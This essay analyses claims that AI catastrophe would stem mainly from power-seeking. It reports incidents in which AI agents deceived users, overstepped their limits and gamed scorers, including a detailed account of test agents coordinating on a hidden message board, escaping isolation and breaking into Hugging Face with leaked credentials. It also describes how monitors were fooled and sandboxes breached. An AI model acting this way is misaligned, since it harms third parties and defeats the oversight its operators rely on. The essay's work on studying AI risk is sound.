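Tests like these use invented situations. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked for evidence from real work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

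METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that asked to stay anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. None of the agents managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from the logs.

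The 44 incidents shouldn't be treated as independent, because they come from a small number of models with similar training, and whatever explains one of them probably explains many others. If we did treat them as independent and gave each the likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.6, we would get seriously mistaken odds of about 300,000 to 1 in favor of a lasting aim. METR also chose its own 18 from more than 100 cases of cheating because they were interesting. And 21 of the public incidents come from reports that Anthropic published about its own models, so the count partly reflects which company discloses most. The incidents are excellent evidence that agents cheat on tasks, but they add little to our knowledge of whether agents would want power afterward.

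The lack of known attempts to gain long-term power is more informative, but its weight depends on what the agents could have done. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Since the agents were bad at hiding, we would probably know about a large attempt if the company that found it had disclosed it.

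The same weakness also gives a calculating agent a reason not to try. Tarsney's results suggest that power is most attractive to an agent with a good chance of getting it, so a system with a lasting aim might behave like one without it until its chances improved. The absence of attempts in early 2026 is therefore better evidence about those agents than about their successors. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and it published the report before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

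METR also collected evidence about safeguards, which affects W but not P. One of its researchers, working inside Anthropic and playing the part of a misbehaving AI, could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR took this as a sign that current models would find those monitors very hard to beat, because they need to reason in writing to do hard things. This result will be much less reassuring if later models can plan an attack without writing it down.

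### Failing without any goal

The two explanations considered so far are a lasting aim and cheating on tasks. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) raises another possibility, that capable AI systems will fail by doing things that serve no goal. If so, many of the worst failures might belong in D.

They split a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the supply-chain system should deliver 100 crates a day. If it always delivers 120, its squared error is 400, all of it from bias. If it delivers 80 on half the days and 120 on the others, its average is right and its squared error is still 400, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues define *error incoherence* as variance divided by error, so it is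 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. They adapt this formula to each kind of task, for example by using the probabilities a model gives to the options in a multiple-choice question.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of the Qwen3 model. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, real software problems to fix, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would want to survive. For most tasks, the models attempted each question at least 30 times. Their clearest result is that variance makes up a larger share of a model's error the longer it reasons or the more actions it takes.

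Models usually reason longer about harder questions, so this could just show that difficulty makes them less coherent. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the *same* question and found more incoherence in the longer attempts, although these were about as accurate as the shorter ones. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget tended to reduce incoherence slightly.

Results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, and the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues separately trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got bigger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for before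 they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They still consider wrong goals dangerous, because if developers reward the wrong thing in training, a capable system may consistently pursue it. The study didn't test for this because its tasks had clear right answers.

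### Is variance the same as incoherence?

Critics objected that this isn't what people usually mean by incoherence. A model that makes almost no errors counts as highly incoherent if those few are inconsistent, and a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent, so coherence in this sense doesn't indicate whether a system can carry out a plan. They also thought the paper overstated the significance of its results on model size, and that a small model's consistent errors show a lack of ability, not a wrong goal.

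The team conceded that the word had caused confusion and that some of its writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues write of incoherent *errors*, describe the link between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures. But the team defended its main inference that a system whose errors are mostly variance won't pursue the same unintended goal from one attempt to the next. If a system schemes consistently, the team argued, its scheming will show up as bias.

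That defense works for a system that misbehaves most of the time. But suppose a system carries out a well-planned takeover in 1% of runs and does its job perfectly in the other 99%. If we score a takeover as 1 and normal work as 0, the error is 0.01, of which 0.0001 is bias squared and 0.0099 is variance. The system's error incoherence is 99%, even though each takeover is coherent. A system that behaves well in every test while it waits for a real opportunity to take over makes no errors to measure.

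The models in the study also date from mid-2025. By early 2026, according to METR, agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, at least where progress was easy to check. Doing that requires an agent to stick to a goal for a long time. This makes it harder to argue that AI systems will be too scattered to carry out a takeover, though it doesn't contradict the study, which is about failures.

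Even if Hägele and colleagues are right about failures in general, the claims about power-seeking concern catastrophes, which may be a very unusual sample of failures. Suppose that, of a million serious AI failures, 99% are random and 1% involve power-seeking. If one random failure in 10,000 grows into a catastrophe, that makes 99 catastrophes. If one power-seeking failure in 50 does, because the system works against the people trying to contain it, that makes 200. Power-seeking would then account for only 1% of the failures but about two-thirds of the catastrophes. Researchers would therefore need to know how often each kind of failure escapes control. They could start to collect this evidence from near misses by recording what the system did when people tried to stop it.

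## Was power-seeking the cause of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

On July 11, 2026, hundreds of AI agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and no human had asked them to attack Hugging Face. Each ExploitGym task names a program and a weakness in it, and the agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the *flag*. The attack was far from an AI catastrophe, but its detailed records make it a better case for testing causal claims than an imagined takeover.

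Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI going through those records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the attack came about. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes in a service all the agents used to install software, and asked for help there. About 1,200 agents found this message board over the next few days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

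Most of them were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, not to get the answers. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the named weakness. They started large joint projects to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they thought Hugging Face might hold clues. One agent found working login credentials exposed online, and the next day it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Most of the agents then active on the board soon joined in. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed on the first night by submitting the flag.

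### Six candidate causes

*Impossible tasks.* ExploitGym unintentionally included programs that can't be exploited through the named weakness, and it estimates that these make up 30–40% of the total. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700. For a task from this group that did come up, the relative-risk formula gives a 98% probability that it would not have if it had been solvable. This figure is rough because the two groups may differ in other ways and because discussing a task isn't the same as joining an attack. Some agents with solvable tasks also used the board, but an agent with an impossible one had set it up.

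OpenAI writes that in many cases, agents were still working on Hugging Face days after they had the right flag, because of a false belief about what the scorer would check. If they had known what it actually checked, they would probably have submitted the flag, which would have ended their runs.

*A highly persistent model.* About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that rarely gave up. Because the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, the research model's persistence may explain the size of the attack better than why it happened. The investigators can't publish exact numbers of runs, so outsiders can't compare how often each model's runs joined the attack.

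*Shared infrastructure.* The service for installing software gave the agents a way to reach both one another and the internet.

*Missing monitoring.* OpenAI had automated monitors reading its models' written reasoning in many other settings, but not in these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it. One team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

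*Gaining access as a means.* By July 10, agents had obtained internet access that they weren't supposed to have, control of a machine that an outside customer was renting, and the Hugging Face credentials. We have to keep these earlier gains separate from the attack, because breaking into a server is itself a way of gaining access. If we counted the break-in as the power-seeking, we would be saying that the attack caused itself.

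A causal model can connect the six. Let I be true if tasks are impossible, B if the agents hold the false belief, H if the model is highly persistent, S if the agents share infrastructure, and M if monitoring is missing. K is true if the agents keep looking for ways to fool the scorer, G if they gain access and one another's help as a means to an end, and A if they attack Hugging Face. L is true if the agents have power as a lasting aim.

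K = I and B and H

G = (K or L) and S

A = G and M

The equations simplify what happened. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, and a few that found it refused to take part. But the model separates two questions that are easy to confuse: whether power-seeking behavior (G) led to the attack, and whether a lasting aim for power (L) caused it.

### The case for calling it power-seeking

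In *Ajeya Cotra*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview about the investigation, Cotra says the agents did many things for "instrumental convergence-type reasons". For example, they worked hard to get better internet access because it might help with all their projects at once. Often they had no specific idea how a new capability would help them cheat.

The agents' written reasoning supports this. The investigators had AI analysts label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, and an agent could have more than one reason.

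| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to hack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Two-thirds wanted infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any goal an agent on a computer might have. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. One remarked that it had drifted from its original task.

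Cotra also points to the scale of the plans. Six months earlier, a typical cheating agent looked for a shortcut that would work within minutes, or at most hours. These agents ran joint research projects for days and seemed willing to continue for weeks. Cotra thinks that if they had found an easy way to launch new agents without a task or a budget from a human, they probably would have started a rogue deployment.

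### The case against

The agents sought all this access in order to pass one test. The AI analysts judged that about 60% of the agents joined mainly to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly to find solutions or other agents' records. Agents constantly considered how much of their budget remained and what they could finish before submitting.

One of the main coordinators sent agents into Hugging Face to look for a connection to the programs in its tasks. They found none, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest. If it did, that looks like cheating limited to its tasks, since an agent that persistently wanted power would have had a reason to keep the access. But the coordinator's record ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget instead.

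The agents also paid little attention to people. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it did. They found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from humans, although the agents put great effort into fooling the automated scorer. An agent that wanted to keep power would have to care whether people could switch it off. Cotra finds the agents' inattention to people the most comforting part of the incident but suspects it was fragile. If the agents had read that humans would check their work, they might have put the same effort into deceiving humans.

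Some agents risked their own runs to get information for the others, which is odd behavior for a system that wants to preserve itself. Many of these volunteers had already seen the flag and thought the scorer would fail them whatever they did. One that still had a large budget agreed only after reasoning that its prospects were perhaps already close to zero. The agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment backed out of its own, because the danger to its task seemed too great for such a small benefit to the group. This behavior makes it harder to argue that the group was seeking power and that its members made sacrifices for it, as soldiers do for an army.

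The agents had a winning answer within hours and kept going for days, but they didn't know they had won. Their persistence is therefore only weak evidence of a lasting aim, since it reveals little about what they would have done after passing. The records show that the agents sought power as a means of passing a test, but contain little evidence that L was true.

### What the investigators could not establish

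The investigation covered events up to July 13. According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters over the next six days. Events in that period may well be better evidence about whether the agents had a lasting aim than the attack on Hugging Face is, but they were outside the scope agreed with OpenAI. The scope also didn't include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances or how training produced their behavior.

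OpenAI had locked the research model away, so the investigators couldn't rerun the test with one factor changed. Cotra thinks it mattered more that the tasks were impossible than that they were about hacking. An OpenAI agent also broke out of its sandbox on a biology task that depended on a missing or broken tool. But to check this properly, someone would have to run the same model on other kinds of impossible tasks.

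The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, to read most of the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they didn't have time to check the labels behind the table of motives in detail.

In its partial account of the training, OpenAI says that during one run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and communicated in unauthorized ways. It says that training reinforced the probing, which may have contributed to the later behavior, and it believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching agents to work in teams. This is plausible, but observing a trend during training, without an intervention to test its effect, doesn't show that these episodes caused the later behavior. The model might have turned out much the same without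 them.

METR had asked for the kind of evidence that could settle this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal to let outside researchers run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally, developers would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behavior disappeared. The article itself shows why such investigations are useful, since it says the goal was to steal solutions even though the investigators had not yet published anything.

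### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access. Each run involved a single agent, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to evade oversight and no goals beyond the assigned task. It attributed the behavior to *recklessness* (continuing a task even when this could do harm) and *biased reasoning* (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing).

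Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the records, changed what they saw, and watched what they did next, which OpenAI's investigators could not do. This works as a but-for test of whether a model's beliefs caused its behavior. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed its behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief doesn't seem to have made much difference. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus went ahead significantly less often, so that assumption probably mattered.

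In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. It now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to the 97 agents whose reasoning mentioned the scorer. Someone could run a similar test on GPT-5.6 Sol by telling it, partway through a run, that the scorer checks only the flag. If Sol then submitted the flag and stopped, that would be much better evidence that the false belief was a cause, at least for that model.

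Anthropic also searched its models and training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behavior appeared during training but didn't become more common as training went on, unlike the probing and unauthorized communication at OpenAI. More alignment training reduced it. Many incidents may well have no single root cause, because in a model like the one above, the attack needs several things at once. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and to records from outside the periods when they happened.

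Some behavior in these incidents also meets a behavioral definition of power-seeking. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. Anthropic's description of this model as reckless fits, since the model seems to have sought the money only to do its task.

### Five claims about one attack

The involvement and dependence claims are about most AI catastrophes, so a single attack can only test the singular claims they are built from. If power-seeking means gaining access as a means (G), it was among the causes of the attack, and the attack depended on it. If the agents had only tried to fool the scorer from inside their sandboxes, without taking internet access or credentials, they couldn't have reached Hugging Face.

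But the attack probably didn't depend on any one agent's power-seeking. Other agents had started a different message board five hours before the main one. If the founder of the main board had never left its note, the earlier board might have grown instead, just as Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown hers.

The answer changes if power-seeking means a lasting aim (L), because the agents' efforts to fool the scorer seem to have been enough to produce G without such an aim. If the agents didn't have the aim, it didn't cause the attack. If they did, either motive was enough to produce the attack, so it would have happened without L, and definitions of causation differ on whether either motive counts as a cause by itself. The attack can therefore support the dependence claim when power-seeking means a kind of behavior, but not when it means a lasting aim.

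The selection claim is weaker. People tend to single out whichever factor is unusual, but whether the power-seeking was unusual depends on the comparison. Joining the attack was unusual among the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, since only about 700 did so, or at most a few percent. But it was normal among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% of which quickly joined.

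It's also hard to separate the power-seeking from the weak safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI tested how readily models compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the models run with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. In the running example, safeguards only stop an AI system that is already seeking power, but these safeguards seem to make a system less likely to start. If they had also cut the number of agents on the board by a factor of 100, about 12 would have been left, probably too few for an attack on this scale.

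Which cause we should single out depends on what we want to fix. The designers of ExploitGym can remove the impossible tasks, but the biology example suggests that other broken tasks would cause the same behavior. Someone training the next model should probably focus on its readiness to overstep when it gets stuck, and someone running the next evaluation should probably focus on isolation and monitoring. OpenAI lists four kinds of misalignment behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. The list doesn't include power-seeking, although the account describes plenty of it.

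For the contrastive claim, we need to say what the agents might have done instead.

| Why did they attack rather than… | What made the difference | Does power-seeking explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| give up? | Persistence, and a readiness to take access that nobody had given them | Partly |
| honestly report that they had failed? | Wanting a pass that they hadn't earned | Only indirectly |
| submit the flag they already had? | The false belief about the scorer | No |

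A persistent agent that never sought power would have kept trying within its limits until its budget ran out. Persistence therefore explains why the agents didn't give up, and power-seeking explains why their persistence led to an attack. They sought access, rather than honestly reporting failure, because they were already trying to cheat. OpenAI is now training models to recognize broken tasks and say so. An agent that did this would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

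A few agents on the board refused to join the attack, and they should make an ideal comparison, since they were copies of the same models with similar tasks. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another, which joined in, acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Saying that only the second agent sought power mostly redescribes what the two did. The difference could even be luck. One of Anthropic's models stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the record, it usually continued the attack.

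We can't determine from one attack whether the share claim is true. Removing the power-seeking would have prevented all of this attack, but so would removing the shared infrastructure, and perhaps so would removing the impossible tasks, correcting the false belief or adding the missing monitoring. The attack was also discovered partly because it hit an outside company. A gradual loss of control, or a person quietly misusing a model, might not leave similar evidence.

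The attack should probably raise our estimates of the other routes to catastrophe too. OpenAI warns that people may deliberately use models with similar abilities to carry out attacks. Suppose that, because of the attack, we double the probability of P in the running example from 0.1 to 0.2 and triple that of D from 0.02 to 0.06. The total probability of catastrophe then rises from about 0.10 to 0.21, but the share of it that would disappear without power-seeking falls from 80% to 71%.

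## How do weak and strong versions get confused, and how can that be prevented?

Suppose a newspaper columnist writes after the July 2026 attack that AI systems have a drive for power that will end in catastrophe. A reader objects that the agents took internet access and passwords to pass a test. The columnist replies, "That's all I meant. They gained access because it was useful." The reader has to agree with this weaker claim, but a week later the columnist is again warning about a drive for power.

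The records of the attack support what the columnist told the reader, but not what the column said. The difference is easy to miss because "power-seeking" fits both claims. *Equivocation* is using a word in two senses in an argument that works only if the sense stays the same. Häggström (2021) reports that Müller and Cannon made this charge against the standard argument for AI risk, objecting that one premise is about general intelligence and another is about instrumental intelligence, so the two premises don't fit together.

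### The tower and the land

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel, in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), named the columnist's maneuver after the medieval *motte-and-bailey* castle, which has a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by pleasant land (the bailey) enclosed by a ditch. People want to live in the bailey, but the ditch stops only small attacks, so when a larger force arrives they withdraw to the dark, damp tower and return once the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is the strong claim someone wants to make, and the motte is the weak claim they fall back on when challenged.

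In the simplest cases, a single ambiguous sentence can express both the weak and the strong claim. "Morality is socially constructed" sounds radical until the speaker explains that "morality" means our beliefs about right and wrong, which of course come partly from society. "AI will seek power" can be ambiguous in the same way. Hardly anyone will deny it if "power" means any ability to achieve one's goals, but many people will if it means control over humanity. Unlike Shackel's baileys, which are exciting falsehoods, the strong claim about AI may be true, but the case for the weak claim doesn't establish it.

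In a later blog post, Shackel distinguishes a motte-and-bailey doctrine from the fallacies that rely on it, because a doctrine is a set of claims and only an argument can be a fallacy. The crudest such argument has the form "Motte, therefore Bailey", and Thorstad's charge of premise shifting is close to an accusation of arguing this way. People also switch between claims without meaning to, as happened in the dispute over "incoherence".

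### When the charge is unfair

*Against accusing people of motte and bailey*, an online essay, accepts that people do this, but its author can't remember a discussion that the concept improved. The problem arises when different people hold the two claims. Suppose Ann has always said that power is useful for most goals and that AI systems might seize it, while Bob has always said that they certainly will. Carl makes Bob's claim until someone challenges him, then switches to Ann's.

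Only Carl is retreating. But a critic who thinks of all three as "the AI doomers" can dismiss anything careful that Ann says as the group's motte. Ann can't defend herself by quoting more careful statements, because the critic will dismiss those too. Answering Ann by refuting Bob is a different mistake. The blogger Scott Alexander calls it the *weak man* fallacy in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), meaning an argument against a real but unrepresentative opponent, and describes it as the mirror image of motte and bailey.

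Shackel argues that we can criticize a doctrine even if different people make its weak and strong claims. If Ann and Bob both declare their support for the doctrine, we can criticize it when Bob uses Ann's defense of the weak claim to protect the strong one. This seems right if they have signed the same manifesto, but not if the critic invented the group.

Readers who commented on the essay suggested two ways to tell the cases apart. One is to check whether the same person shifts between the claims in a single work, or across works that are meant to be consistent. The other is to ask whether the person will say publicly that the strong claim is wrong. If Ann refuses to say that she disagrees with Bob, and Bob's claims keep winning support for her cause, the suspicion is more reasonable.

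A debate in Human Progress's newsletter includes a similar concession, this time from a skeptic. The skeptic argued that there was no evidence of a persistent objective that today's models defend across contexts. The other participant replied that even without one, the models aren't "completely indifferent" to being shut down, since they sometimes resist it in a brittle, local way. The skeptic said "Fair enough" and moved on to whether a model really cares.

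We can also tell which version a person is relying on by looking at what they recommend. If Ann only wants companies to monitor their AI agents, her weak claim may be enough. If she wants everyone to stop working on misuse because AI takeover is the real danger, she is relying on a stronger claim than the one she has defended.

### What follows from what

People can also confuse the five versions of the claim that AI catastrophe would come mainly from power-seeking. An example with ten equally likely AI catastrophes can show which versions support which others.

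| From | To | Does it follow? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Involvement | Yes | If a catastrophe would not have happened without the power-seeking, the power-seeking is among its causes |
| Involvement | Dependence | No | All ten are AI takeovers, but in six of them people would have lost control anyway |
| Dependence | Share | No | Six depend on power-seeking, but training it away makes misuse easier and adds two new catastrophes, so the total falls only from ten to six |
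| Share | Dependence | No | In all ten, a second power-seeking system would have taken over if the first had not |
| Share | Selection | No | All ten need both power-seeking and weak safeguards, so removing either one prevents them all |
| Selection | Share | No | Power-seeking stands out as the cause of one takeover, but the other nine catastrophes are wars |
| Contrastive | Share | No | Power-seeking explains why that one takeover was not a contained accident, but there are still nine wars |

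The fourth row may be surprising, but the dependence claim is about one AI system at a time, while the share claim is about all of them together. The attack on Hugging Face was similar. It depended on the agents seeking access, but it probably would still have happened if any one of them had not.

The dependence and share claims are either both true or both false if only one AI system could take over, if removing its power-seeking changes nothing else, and if power-seeking never prevents a catastrophe. The running example meets all three conditions, and its figures for involvement, dependence and share are all about 80%. Someone who learned about the subject from a model like that could easily mistake the three claims for one.

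Even in the running example, the selection claim can hold when the others don't. Suppose we raise the probability of the other routes (D) from 0.02 to 0.5. People would still single out power-seeking as the cause of a takeover, because it would still be much rarer than weak safeguards. But the total probability of catastrophe would be 0.54, and removing power-seeking would lower it only to 0.5, so power-seeking's share would fall to about 7%.

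### One slide on each side

Advocates may move from "power is useful for most goals" to "AI systems will seize it". *Instrumental Convergence*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists things that a superintelligent AI might do. These include hiding copies of itself, building factories that humans can't shut down, and permanently removing humanity's ability to create rival AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares write that such a system is "likely to converge on" these actions "regardless of what goals it's ultimately pursuing", because they are "useful in the pursuit of almost any goal".

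Thorstad's example of robbing a bank shows that the reason is too weak to support the conclusion. But Yudkowsky and Soares stress the word "almost". They accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about humans, and their final warning is about building ones that don't care about us at all. They are also describing a system that could probably win, the case in which Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most useful for prediction. Their full argument has at least three parts: power is useful, the system won't care enough about people to hold back, and it can succeed. Thorstad mainly disagrees with the second part, which a reader who goes straight from usefulness to action will miss.

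*The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026) has a similar gap. It supposes that AI systems are very capable, want slightly different things from us, and act on what they want, and then says that "the rest follows from ordinary strategic logic." But Thorstad's green-tea system also wants something slightly different from us, and it is harmless. Whether the rest follows depends on what the difference is and how much the system cares about it.

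Skeptics may conclude that power-seeking will not cause a catastrophe because today's models show no lasting drive for power. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) checks the argument for existential risk against the record of 2023–2025. It finds no sustained self-improvement, no "autonomous strategic awareness" and no lethal misalignment that resists correction. It concludes that current models are "devoid of the properties that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible", and that the existential-risk thesis functions mainly as an ideological distraction from surveillance capitalism and the concentration of computing power.

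The thesis is about future systems, though, while the record covers systems that were too weak to take over. Suppose we give even odds that future systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. If they will, we think there is a 95% chance that their weak predecessors would show no sign of it. If they won't, the chance is 100%. Seeing no sign then lowers our estimate only from 50% to 49%. The record would count for more if advocates had predicted clear signs by 2025. The paper's claim about distraction is a separate argument. It could be right even if the danger is real, because a real danger can also distract people from other problems.

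A skeptic could close the gap with a reason to expect future systems to resemble present ones, and Boudry (2026) offers one in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*. He compares AI development to the domestication of animals, because people decide which systems get to "reproduce" and choose friendly, obedient ones. On this view, we shouldn't expect AI systems to develop instincts for self-preservation unless we let them evolve by blind natural selection. This is the right kind of argument for the strong skeptical claim, but it is about instincts, and a system without a survival instinct could still resist shutdown in order to finish a task.

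Other skeptics don't go as far as concluding that we are safe. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) finds it hard to imagine current models consuming the world to recount a pile of paperclips, and says that this "seems to refute the concerns around instrumental convergence". That inference is too quick, for the same reason. But the article then warns that newer training methods could produce stranger goals, and that even humanlike AI systems might fight people over scarce resources.

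A writer can also openly replace a strong claim with a more moderate one. Amodei rejects the view that training will *inevitably* make AI systems seek power, because it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He argues instead that AI systems develop many strange behaviors, some of which will be coherent and persistent, and some of which will be destructive. He concludes that misalignment is a real risk but not inevitable or even probable from first principles.

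Amodei's examples include an AI that decides it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players by exterminating humanity. He says such cases aren't exactly power-seeking, which is true if the term refers to a motive. But an AI that defeats humanity has almost certainly seized a great deal of control, whatever its motive, so the example would count if the term refers to behavior. A reader could therefore take his moderate claim as evidence for or against the involvement claim, depending on the definition.

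### Checking a sentence

We can avoid most of these confusions by stating a claim in full before using it. We should name the agent, the sense of power, the outcome, the contrast, the intervention, the share and the time span. We should also say beforehand what evidence would count against the claim. Then we should put the full claim back into the argument and check that the conclusion still follows.

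Shackel gives an example of the last step. Michel Foucault made some startling statements about truth and power, but he defined "truth" as, roughly, a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaces "truth" with that definition throughout the passage, which leaves some rather ordinary remarks about institutions. We can do the same with "AI systems will seek power, so humanity will lose control". On the broadest definition of seeking power, this becomes "AI systems will put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, so humanity will lose control". The first half is now easy to believe, but it no longer supports the conclusion that humanity will lose control.

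In the summary of its guide, 80,000 Hours writes that stopping power-seeking AI systems from taking control away from humans is "one of the most pressing problems" that people could work on today. As a full example, the table shows one way to complete this sentence.

| What to state | Completed version |
|---|---|
| Agent and sense of power | AI systems that, on their own initiative and for any motive, gain control over resources or people |
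| Outcome | Humans permanently lose control over their future |
| Contrast | The same systems pursue the same goals modestly, and people contain the harm |
| Intervention | A research program that makes weak safeguards half as likely |
| Share | None, because the sentence compares this problem with other problems and not with the rest of AI risk |
| Time span | By 2050 |

The guide doesn't settle all of these. The intervention could have been training that makes AI systems less inclined to seek power, since that would also prevent them from disempowering anyone. With these choices, the sentence becomes:

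*By 2050, AI systems acting on their own initiative may gain so much control that humans permanently lose theirs, although the same systems would have done only containable harm if they had pursued their goals modestly. A research program on safeguards could reduce this risk by enough to be among the best uses of the people and money it needs.*

This version is less memorable than the original, but we can now say what would count against it. We might agree to withdraw it if, after five years, test agents got past the new safeguards as often as the old ones, or if the same money would clearly save more lives elsewhere. It's important to decide this in advance, because otherwise a defender can count every badly behaved system as confirmation and claim that any well-behaved one is hiding its aims.

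In the running example, the research program lowers the probability of weak safeguards (W) from 0.8 to 0.4. We can check whether the conclusion still follows by comparing this program with a rival that halves the probability of the other routes (D), then repeating the comparison with those routes ten times as likely as we assumed.

| | D is 0.02 | D is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that would disappear without power-seeking | 80% | 24% |
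| Fall in total risk from halving W | 3.9 percentage points | 3.2 percentage points |
| Fall in total risk from halving D | 0.9 percentage points | 9.2 percentage points |

The safeguards program has almost the same benefit in both columns, though the share claim is true in the first and false in the second. So the conclusion that this is "one of the most pressing problems" doesn't depend on the share claim. A defender of the guide can accept that most of the risk may come from elsewhere and still keep the conclusion, if a reduction of about three percentage points is realistic.

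"*The* most pressing problem in AI" would be a different claim. If the two programs cost the same, the safeguards program is the better choice in the first column and the worse one in the second. The guide also mentions that 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but that ranking covers AI risk in general. Someone who remembered it as a ranking of power-seeking would be replacing it with a much stronger claim.

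### Which policies need which version

A policy can need much less than its supporters claim, or much more.

| Policy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Monitor AI agents and limit their access | None of the five versions, only a risk from power-seeking large enough to justify the cost |
| Slow down the development of the most capable systems | None of the five versions, but a high total risk that slowing down would reduce |
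| Make a developer pay for a particular disaster | A singular claim that its system's power-seeking caused the disaster, and a duty that the developer failed to meet |
| Require training against power-seeking in preference to stronger safeguards | The selection claim, on the ground that the training is cheaper or more reliable |
| Give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts | A contrastive claim, that the lack of these rights would lead them to seize resources rather than bargain for them |
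| Relax other precautions once AI systems stop seeking power | The share claim, and a remaining risk that is small enough to accept |
| Allow only one closely supervised project to build advanced AI | The share claim, and evidence that the project's leaders won't seize power themselves |

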